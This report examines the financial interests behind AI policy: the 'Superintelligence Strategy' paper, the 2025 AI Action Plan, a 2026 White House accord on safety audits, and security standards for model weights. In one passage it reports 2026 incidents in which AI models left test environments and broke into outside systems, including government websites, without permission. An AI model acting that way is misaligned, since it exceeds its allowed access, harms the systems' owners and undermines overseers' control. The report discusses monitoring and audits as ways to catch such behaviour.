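That three-year contract is worth up to $500 million. The Army had already bought 13,000 of the company's Merops interceptors, which ram enemy drones in the air. At the quoted price of about $15,000 each, they would have cost roughly $195 million. In October the company won an order for 8,000 more drones in a Pentagon competition, Terrill (2026) reported in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. All these American sales became public at least a year after the paper. In March 2025 Schmidt had a young company with good prospects, which would improve if the Pentagon took his advice.

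### Hendrycks's one-dollar salary

Hendrycks had far less to gain. He has advised Elon Musk's company xAI since 2023 for $1 a year and no shares. In November 2024 he also began advising Wang's Scale AI for $12 a year, again without shares, according to Goldman (2024) in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. An April 2025 biography, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), still listed the xAI post on the same terms.

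In 2024, Hendrycks helped draft SB-1047, a California bill on AI safety, while holding shares in Gray Swan, a start-up that sells security tools for AI models. Critics said the bill's auditing requirements would bring Gray Swan customers. In July, the company replied that it was not an auditing firm and would not design products to meet the bill's requirements, but that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" (Gray Swan, 2024). He stayed on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, put the value of the shares at about 20 million dollars.

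Giving up that much is strong evidence that money did not motivate Hendrycks. His ties can still benefit the companies. Goldman noted that the appointment gave Scale an adviser with connections across the industry and could help its relations with the incoming Trump administration. Hendrycks's nonprofit also does research with Scale, and the newsletter that presented the strategy also presented their joint test of whether AI models lie. Hendrycks also has a professional stake that selling shares could not remove, since he has built his career on the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

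### The Manhattan Project that the authors opposed

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended the kind of race that "Superintelligence Strategy" argues against. It asked Congress to fund a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The programme would have resembled the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and would have funded leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies through multiyear contracts.

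One of the 12 commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was then a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. The following month Trump chose him for a senior post at the State Department. Palantir could have sold software to such a project, but it does not build leading general models or run giant datacentres, so Microsoft, Amazon or OpenAI would probably have earned more. Helberg also had only one vote. His tie to Palantir is a clear conflict of interest, but it does little to explain what the whole commission recommended.

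Hendrycks and colleagues thought the plan would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They argued that a huge desert facility would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack", and that China would not stand by while the United States finished it. They also argued against relying on fortified datacentres, because MAIM works only if each government believes that rivals can attack its project. The philosophical article *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be much less stable.

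This partly conflicts with the paper's call for better information security, because measures that keep out a criminal gang also slow down a foreign intelligence service. Security that could stop terrorists but not a superpower would serve both aims. It would also cost less than security against everyone, so contractors would earn less from it.

Scale could have expected work from the kind of national AGI programme that "Superintelligence Strategy" opposes, since such a programme would need training data. But a government project might also have taken business from Scale's private customers, so the overall effect on the company is hard to work out. Schmidt's drone company stood to lose almost nothing from the paper's advice, because a superintelligence project has little use for interceptor drones and would have competed with them for public money.

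### Who objected, and to what

The technology site Gizmodo argued in *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* that Schmidt and Wang were selling both a frightening future and the products to meet it, citing White Stork and Scale's new Pentagon contract. The article describes their businesses accurately, but its explanation fits only the part of the paper about military AI. Neither man was known to sell chip tracking or remote datacentres, and a businessman who only wanted to sell weapons had no need to propose international inspections. Gizmodo also conceded at the end of the article that sabotaging dangerous AI projects "might be a good thing".

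Transformer asked whether MAIM would work and did not discuss the authors' businesses. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because a government knows that a nuclear strike would ruin it, can see the missiles coming and can be sure of retaliating. None of these conditions fully applies to AI. China might doubt that superintelligence would give the United States lasting dominance. It might not be able to tell when an American project had advanced far enough to warrant sabotage, because AI progresses gradually. And its sabotage might fail, leaving it to face a superintelligent rival that knew it had attacked.

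Transformer expected China to carry out constant low-level sabotage, because that is cheap, but to avoid an attack serious enough to stop the project. It expected the United States to see this and race anyway. The defence scholar Michael Horowitz, quoted in the article, said that a government would have to be "almost absolutely certain" that losing the race meant ruin before it started a war over it. The paper proposes clearer warnings and inspections to address this uncertainty, and Transformer allowed that they might do so. But inspections require cooperation between governments that are threatening to sabotage each other, and that cooperation is the hardest part of the scheme to arrange.

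Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) is a commentary on the paper from RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its work for the US government. Two of the three researchers have also proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand a crisis.

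Under MAIM, peace depends on each side's projects being easy to damage. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, think a country that can absorb damage has less reason to panic and is a less tempting target. Their plan would also create business, since someone would have to build the spare capacity.

### What governments took up

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, wanted quick results. Its director said in the *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". No government has publicly made MAIM its doctrine or opened its AI projects to a rival's inspectors. Congress has considered chip tracking separately, with other companies on both sides. In November 2025 Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose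 is to speed up scientific research with AI.

Later policy matches the paper most clearly on drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon started Drone Dominance, a programme to spend a billion dollars on cheap American drones. It orders more from firms whose drones score well in tests. Perennial came first in the long-range strike category in 2026, and Neros, a rival, won a larger order, for 14,000 drones.

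A rule against Chinese parts also reduced the competition. Most of the start-ups competing for 300 million dollars in contracts could not meet it, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. In Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt had called for more resilient supply chains for military technology, and a strict rule on parts favours any company that can already comply. However, Congress first barred the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese components in the defence act for 2020, more than five years before the paper was published and before Schmidt had a drone company.

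The advice in "Superintelligence Strategy" that made one of its authors money was adopted, while its advice on deterrence and inspections was not. The wars in Ukraine and Iran explain the drone purchases better than influence does, because they gave the Army a reason to want the interceptor whoever owned the company. Iran was attacking American forces with Shahed drones that cost 30,000 to 50,000 dollars each, and the Army could bring them down with an interceptor at half the price or less. Magill reported that Merops had already intercepted thousands of them in Ukraine.

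### How the paper fares on the four tests

The authors could gain very different amounts. Suppose the Pentagon spends the full 500 million dollars on Perennial's drones and the company keeps 10 per cent as profit. That would be 50 million dollars, or about a quarter of one per cent of Schmidt's fortune, which the Tech Transparency Project put at 19 billion dollars. He may care about the company's success for other reasons. Wang's company depended more on this kind of work, since defence has been the fastest-growing part of its business. Hendrycks's advisory pay is nominal.

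"Superintelligence Strategy" discloses its authors' business interests poorly. The title page of the expert version lists the three names without their jobs, and the main text has no statement of financial interests. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter introduced Schmidt as a former chief executive of Google and Wang as the head of Scale, but left out Schmidt's drone company and Hendrycks's role at Scale. In their Time article, Hendrycks and Schmidt did not mention that Schmidt made the kind of military technology whose supply chains they wanted to strengthen. This information was public, as Gizmodo's article shows, but a legislator who read only the paper would not have learned it. The paper could have included it in two sentences.

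The advice that ran most clearly against the authors' interests was to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence holds back a country's own AI development as well as its rival's. That slowdown would have hurt the AI companies that bought Scale's data. The authors deserve some credit for this advice, though less than Hendrycks does for giving up his shares, because the advice would have hurt them only if governments had followed it.

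People with no evident stake in the authors' companies shared much of the paper's diagnosis but were less supportive of its remedy. Transformer agreed that a Manhattan Project would be dangerous, and RAND's researchers warned against an all-out race. The RAND team was not wholly separate from the project, however, since the paper's acknowledgements thank Rehman. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, accepted that superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone who was not building it.

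"Superintelligence Strategy" may discuss drones because of its authors' businesses, although a strategist with no drone company who had watched the war in Ukraine could easily have discussed them too. The businesses do not explain why the paper includes MAIM, which would create almost no demand for their products.

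## What AI companies asked of the White House, and what it adopted

In January 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan. The White House was collecting public advice on it in March, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their paper. The consultation drew more than 10,000 replies, including one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The plan came out that July. Fourteen months later, the same four companies, along with xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to check their own models and bring in outside auditors.

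The companies' requests for the plan are public, so anyone can compare them with what the companies got. There is no public record of what they requested for the accord, but it is only a page long, so it is easy to see what it commits them to.

### The plan beside the requests

The Action Plan lists more than 90 steps, nearly all for federal agencies to carry out. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than private firms (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Companies therefore stood to gain mostly from what agencies would do, such as approving a power line sooner or buying more software.

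| Subject | What companies asked for | What the plan contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI: relief from state bills for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. Google: a federal law overriding state rules on the most advanced models | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding. No override | Partly adopted |
| Energy and permits | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: faster permits and more power. Anthropic also wanted 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Shorter environmental reviews, and federal land for datacentres. No target in gigawatts | Mostly adopted |
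| Copyright | OpenAI and Google: freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Nothing | Not adopted |
| Chip exports | Anthropic: tighter limits. Google: lighter burdens on American cloud companies. OpenAI: more sales of American AI to friendly countries | Stricter enforcement, and a programme to sell American AI to allies | Partly adopted |
| Government testing | Anthropic: federal staff able to test models for security risks. OpenAI: voluntary testing through a single federal office | Testing in partnership with developers, led by a Commerce Department centre | Adopted |
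| Government purchasing | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: quicker and wider federal use of AI | Language models for all staff whose work could benefit, on condition that the models are free of ideological bias | Adopted, with a condition |
| Open models | Meta: support for models that anyone can download | Encouragement for such models, and cheaper computing for researchers | Adopted |

The plan does not mention copyright, so the companies' request was neither adopted nor rejected there. Trump supported the companies in a speech on the day the plan was published, saying that nobody could run a successful AI programme if they had to pay for every article or book. The speech did not change the law, and authors were already suing several of the companies.

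Influence is easier to see where companies disagreed, because the White House could not please everyone. Anthropic got stronger enforcement of the limits on chip sales to China. But nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the administration would let it sell China a chip that Anthropic had wanted blocked.

OpenAI and Google wanted relief from state AI laws. Anthropic did not ask for it, and in June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a newspaper article against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the House of Representatives had passed in May. Forty state attorneys general objected to the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A policy paper was unlikely to achieve what Congress had just rejected, so the White House turned to federal funding to pressure states, which gave OpenAI and Google a much weaker version of what they wanted.

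OpenAI later changed its request. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", a national framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint came out in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI had good reason to want one set of rules in both 2025 and 2026 because it sells in every state, but in 2026 it accepted that the set would include some of the rules it had wanted relief from.

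Several of the requests also had support from people with no commercial interest in them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wanted special zones where datacentres could get permits quickly. A week before he left office, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI datacentres, and in 2024 his Commerce Department had advised against restricting open models for the time being. Other outside groups had less success. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding limits on powerful AI, asked for compulsory off-switches, which the plan does not include.

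### China as a reason to regulate less

The companies' replies relied heavily on competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's remark that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, because moving a month faster does more for its security than any oversight could. To people who accept this, leaving companies alone looks patriotic and proposing a safety rule looks like helping China.

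Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if a technical lead lasts long enough to be useful, the rules slow companies down substantially, and the security gained from moving faster outweighs the new dangers of having no rules.

Abiri challenges the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in the 13 months to early 2025. In response to the second, Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. In response to the third, Abiri says that a lack of rules could lead first to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, then to help with biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

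The figures on the shrinking gap could support either side. OpenAI used the same trend to argue for speed. Its reply cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled investors that January, as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. If a lead can disappear within a year, a company can argue that the country has no time to spare, and Abiri can argue that such a brief advantage isn't worth a lasting loss of safety. Which of them is right depends on what a country could do with a few months' lead. A lead that short would matter very little for an office chatbot, but it might matter a great deal for a system that finds flaws in an enemy's networks.

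There is less evidence for the second assumption. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Carmakers had years to adapt to those, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. The third assumption matters most, and Abiri makes a good point about it that the companies did not really answer in their replies. A safety rule that prevents a catastrophe at home is itself a security measure, so it makes little sense to consider only how much the rule slows development.

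The companies can fairly reply that the rivalry with China is real. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, so OpenAI did not exaggerate when it described that ambition. Abiri does not deny the rivalry and accepts that AI creates national security problems, but disagrees with the companies about whether weaker rules would help solve them.

Abiri's account fits OpenAI and Google better than Anthropic, which cited the same rivalry with China as a reason for more government testing and stricter export controls. Those measures would mostly hurt Chinese developers and Nvidia, so Anthropic's argument suited its interests too.

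### Why a match does not prove influence

The order of events weakens the case that the companies' letters produced the plan, and some of the overlap may come from the administration's influence on the letters. In January 2025 Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American AI leadership. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. When OpenAI and Google sent their replies on 13 March, the White House's preferences were broadly known, and the companies had reason to ask for things it was already inclined to give.

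The companies had other ways to reach the administration before March. Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and technology investors had supported his campaign. These contacts could have shaped the administration's views before it asked for written comments. Even a close resemblance between the companies' letters and the plan can't show whether that happened.

Even a more exact comparison of the replies with the plan would not show who had persuaded whom. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly a policy text emphasises goals such as national security or competition. The tool is designed to make priorities visible, not to judge whether a policy works. Someone could use a similar tool on all 10,000 replies to find out whose priorities came closest to the plan's. That would be worth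 knowing, since almost any plan would match some of so many replies.

Better evidence of influence would be a provision that only one company had wanted, with drafts or meeting notes showing that it was added after the company asked for it. None of the adopted requests in the table was unique to one company.

### David Sacks, investor and adviser

A company has little need to write to the White House if an investor in its industry is helping to make the policy. Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who had come from Scale AI; Secretary of State Marco Rubio; and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and kept his ties to it while working for the White House as a special government employee, the same status Schmidt had held on the national commission.

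The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. He had sold some holdings when he took the job, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. These waivers let an official work on matters that affect his own finances if the government judges his interest too small to influence him. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the story's account of a conflict of interest was false.

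Sacks, like Schmidt, could have both believed in his advice and stood to gain from it. His public filings did not give the value of the stakes he had kept, so outsiders cannot work out how much he could gain. Cheaper power and lighter regulation would help AI start-ups, and someone with small stakes in several hundred technology companies would benefit from almost anything that helped the industry. But Sacks had also argued for light regulation in public, and Trump presumably chose him partly for that reason, so he would probably have given the same advice even if he had sold every share.

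### How the accord came about

In 2026 AI models began breaking into other organisations' computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. In late September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

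For a while the White House seemed to be moving towards government oversight, and in May it was considering a working group that could oversee the testing of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed this as "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). At the G7 summit in June, AI companies' leaders asked governments to share some oversight duties with them through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 governments to agree, provided that they and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable.

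The accord that Trump and the company leaders signed on 29 September meets neither condition. The companies agreed to meet regularly and write safety standards among themselves. The accord also contains no slowdown, though some of them had suggested one. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the White House meeting followed suggestions from technology leaders that they slow development of the most advanced AI or risk losing control of it.

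Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the administration's new name for AI. Trump signed an order that day telling federal agencies to use the name, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Four layers of checks

Each company that trains and deploys the most advanced models commits itself to four things.

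1. Internal controls: the company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. It watches for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that models do not break into systems.
2. An internal team: other employees check that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator: someone independent assesses whether the controls are working.
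4. A board committee: independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

This design is reasonable and close to how large companies check their accounts. Engineers under pressure to release a product may overlook a fault that a separate team would catch. If managers ignore that team, an outsider can tell the board.

The accord requires auditors to check only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass as long as they worked the way it had designed them. For example, if a company decides to search its test logs for break-ins once a month, an auditor could confirm that it does so without considering whether a month is too long. Auditors can also assess whether the controls are strong enough, but the accord doesn't require them to.

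The companies appear free to choose their own auditors and do not have to publish the findings, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pointed out. The accord does not specify who will pay the auditors, but each company is to "partner with" one, so the company will presumably pay. That would give an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to go easy on the client.

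Financial auditors have the same problem, because the companies they check also pay them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent directors responsible for hiring a public company's auditor, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a body to inspect audit firms. The accord's board committee could do the hiring if a company let it, but the accord has nothing like the consulting ban or the inspection body.

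The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements and states no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Under ordinary law, a company could still be liable for deceiving customers or investors if it falsely claimed to have passed independent audits, but a company that quietly stopped doing audits might not be liable. The signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

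### Self-policing, "a start" or a job done

Critics and supporters largely agree that the accord is a form of self-policing, but they disagree about whether that is enough. Trump himself praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

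Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions, and concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get and what it covers. Wheeler writes for the Brookings Institution, which takes unrestricted donations from Google, Amazon and Meta, according to a disclosure in his article *The empty national AI policy framework*. Two of those donors signed the accord he was criticising, so if the donations affected his view, they should have made it milder.

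Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks was more satisfied, and in a post on X he credited Trump with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to each side. Companies disclosed many of them themselves, so internal monitoring can catch failures, and firms will sometimes admit to them without being legally required to. However, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had something like the accord's first two layers, and these produced warnings, but no one could make the executives act on them. An independent board committee might have done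 so if the warnings had reached it and its directors had been willing to delay a product, while a regulator with the power to stop a release would not have needed the executives' cooperation.

Anthropic's support for outside checks deserves the same scrutiny. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad questions whether the way Anthropic allows independent evaluations of its models will lead to meaningful oversight. A company that decides who may test its models, and on what terms, keeps considerable control over the result even when the testers are honest.

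### Who sells the audits

Audit firms quickly saw a business opportunity. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that already sells accredited checks of AI systems. Five weeks after the signing, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord encouraging but warned of a serious gap. The accord does not define who is qualified to assess AI systems, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore keep their promise whether they hired a demanding auditor or a lenient one.

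Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then gets paid to judge them. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' work. She also mentions a new product from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The product combines SOC 2, a standard examination of how a company protects its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

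If governments or customers adopted Desai's standards, established firms like Schellman would find it easier to meet them than a new firm of AI researchers would, so costly standards can favour established firms among auditors too. Hendrycks answered a similar charge over Gray Swan by giving up his shares. Desai cannot easily give up her company, but Fortune disclosed above her article that Schellman sells the services she discusses.

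Desai's advice holds up well despite her commercial interest. Congress imposed similar rules on financial auditors after seeing what happened without them, and Wheeler, who does not sell audits, also objects that the companies can define their own oversight. Desai goes against her commercial interest in one place, where she says audits must stay affordable for small developers.

The accord's six signatories are a small market for auditors, and the cost of these audits would be negligible for a few of the world's largest companies. Auditors could probably earn more from the many businesses that buy or sell AI agents, which may come to expect the same checks. Nothing suggests that audit firms lobbied for the accord, but they seem to have benefited because they were ready when it came.

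### Who gained, and who else agreed

The plan probably helped AI companies most by speeding up construction, because a datacentre earns nothing while it waits years for power. Government purchasing brought in little at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, which makes sense only if they expected to charge more later or gain in some other way.

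The accord's signatories will spend some staff time on it and pay auditors' fees. In return, they have a document signed by the president to show worried customers, and no new regulator. These benefits were more valuable because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

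Disclosure is a smaller problem for the companies than for the officials. Readers of OpenAI's letter knew that OpenAI had written it and what the company sold. A reader of the Action Plan would have had to look up Sacks's filings to learn about his investments, and even the filings did not show what the investments were worth.

Amodei's calls to slow down are the clearest case of advice against interest, especially since Anthropic is about to raise money from the public. A slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than it seems if it also bound its rivals, because Anthropic could then keep its place in the market. Signing the accord is much weaker evidence of good faith, because it required so little. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for government testing in 2025 is similarly weak evidence, because they asked for a form of testing they could accept.

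The plan and the accord differ most clearly in their support from people without a stake. Much of the plan had such support, particularly faster permits and federal testing, and a government that wanted to build quickly would probably have adopted these measures without any letter from OpenAI. The accord's checks also have wide support as a minimum, but independent critics reject the decision to leave them voluntary, which benefited the companies most. Commercial interest is therefore a more plausible explanation for the accord's lack of enforcement than for anything in the plan. Even so, the administration had disliked AI regulation since its first week in office and may not have needed much persuading.

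## Guarding datacentres and model weights

The September accord is mainly about stopping AI models from doing harm, but AI companies also have to stop people from stealing the models. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it cheaply and without the developer's safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that a thief could generate a thousand words with a stolen model for less than a cent.

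Model weights take up terabytes, which makes them hard to steal unnoticed. Research ideas are much harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a rival could pick up a valuable technique from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Saboteurs might also tamper with training data or damage a datacentre without taking anything.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report grouped attackers by skill and resources and assigned a security level, from SL1 to SL5, to the protection needed against each group. Companies, standards writers and policy researchers now use this scale.

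| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Disk encryption, staff training, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Locked or guarded datacentres, tight limits on access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
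| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The scale draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at leading AI companies. They largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. A legislator who wanted to make SL5 compulsory would therefore be relying on an informed but disputed guess. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

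A nonprofit task force has since drafted detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which assumes an attacker with 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. A company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, in buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping. Staff would need the highest of five grades of vetting to enter the secure areas unescorted, and could not work there alone. A company could hardly sell public access to a model on such a network, but the draft is mainly for a company whose AI has begun to do most of its AI research. At that stage, the model may be more valuable to the company for internal use than as a product.

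Companies' current security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", one of the draft's authors said in a talk, *Security*. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, which suggests that most had not yet reached SL3. They thought SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. By that estimate, a company starting in 2026 would reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest, but the task force wants companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029.

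### Who is asking for state-grade protection

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI write that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab. They call for a new datacentre with security built in from the start, and for operations to disrupt rival countries' projects. They warn that work on a gigawatt-scale site might have to begin within months. A month earlier, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had advised against relying on fortified datacentres. Gladstone is a small American firm that has run briefings on AI for government employees. The State Department paid for its previous report, under a contract that Time put at $250,000. The new report's executive summary names no funder and does not describe Gladstone's business.

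Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, many of them anonymous, and redacted parts of the text. The public cases they cite include deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff and a Google engineer who took AI trade secrets. These show that China-linked spies and thieves are active and sometimes succeed, but not that they have got into every lab. Insiders told Gladstone that state hackers were regularly stealing model weights, which would be far more serious, but outsiders cannot check this. Saying that every lab has "almost certainly" been penetrated is threat inflation on the public evidence alone, though the redacted evidence may be better.

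Congress made a more modest request, for security guidance. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in the House that June, and Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, according to FedScoop. The bill would require the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and protects government secrets, to write a "playbook" for defending AI from foreign adversaries. That December, the annual defence act required the NSA to publish guidance with much the same aim, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

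Another section of the defence act creates an obligation to buy, which guidance does not. It orders physical and cyber security standards for AI that will become requirements in the relevant Pentagon contracts, according to Lawfare. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes that the Pentagon must weigh the standards' costs against their benefits. Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, saw a business opportunity and told suppliers that the intelligence provisions signalled "increased demand" for secure AI. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) welcomed the security provisions and linked them to the firm's own work testing AI models. Neither document shows that its publisher had lobbied for the law.

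AI companies have also sought government help. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, Anthropic asked for faster security clearances for industry staff and classified channels to the intelligence agencies. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which raises the possibility that private vetting will be inadequate without new legal powers. Gekker and colleagues propose that the public share the cost through subsidies, tax incentives or purchasing commitments.

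Three of the 12 people who wrote that agenda work for Irregular, which tests security for AI companies and governments. Its chief executive also co-wrote the RAND report that created the five levels, which Irregular advertises in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The agenda's disclosure statement says that its advice could "expand the market" for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the study. RAND gave the statement to its peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The statement is the best disclosure of authors' interests in any strategy document discussed so far, but it leaves out Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor that employs another of the authors.

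### Who earns the money, and who pays it

Testing firms like Irregular would earn fees from audits and staged attacks. Construction firms would build the shielded rooms. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already run cloud facilities for classified work, so they would have a head start over any competitor that had to build its own.

Chipmakers could gain from confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps weights encrypted except inside the processor using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step. But Thiergart and colleagues found that even Nvidia's Blackwell chips fell short of what SL5 needs, so the standard would create demand for new hardware as well as existing products. Contributors to their draft include the heads of ZeroRISC, Tinfoil and Lucid Computing, which sell security technology for chips or AI systems.

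In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a one-gigawatt AI datacentre, the size of Gladstone's site, costs 50 to 60 billion dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that state-grade security adds 10 per cent to a 50-billion-dollar site, and that the company can deduct whatever it spends from profits taxed at the federal rate of 21 per cent.

| Who pays the 5 billion dollars | Cost to the AI company after tax | Cost to taxpayers | Suppliers' sales |
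|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 3.95 billion | 1.05 billion | 5 billion |
| Half each | 1.98 billion | 3.02 billion | 5 billion |
| The government | Nothing | 5 billion | 5 billion |

The suppliers sell the same amount in every case, so they care only that somebody has to buy. The AI company saves almost 4 billion dollars if the government pays, which gives it a reason to describe its security as national defence rather than a cost of doing business.

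Gekker and colleagues make a reasonable economic argument for sharing the cost of security between companies and the government. Each extra layer of security costs more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to the public. But a company's weights are also among its most valuable assets, and it would want to protect them from criminals and competitors even if no foreign government were interested. Public money is easiest to justify for the extra security needed to stop a foreign intelligence service, beyond what a prudent company would buy anyway.

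### Small developers and open models

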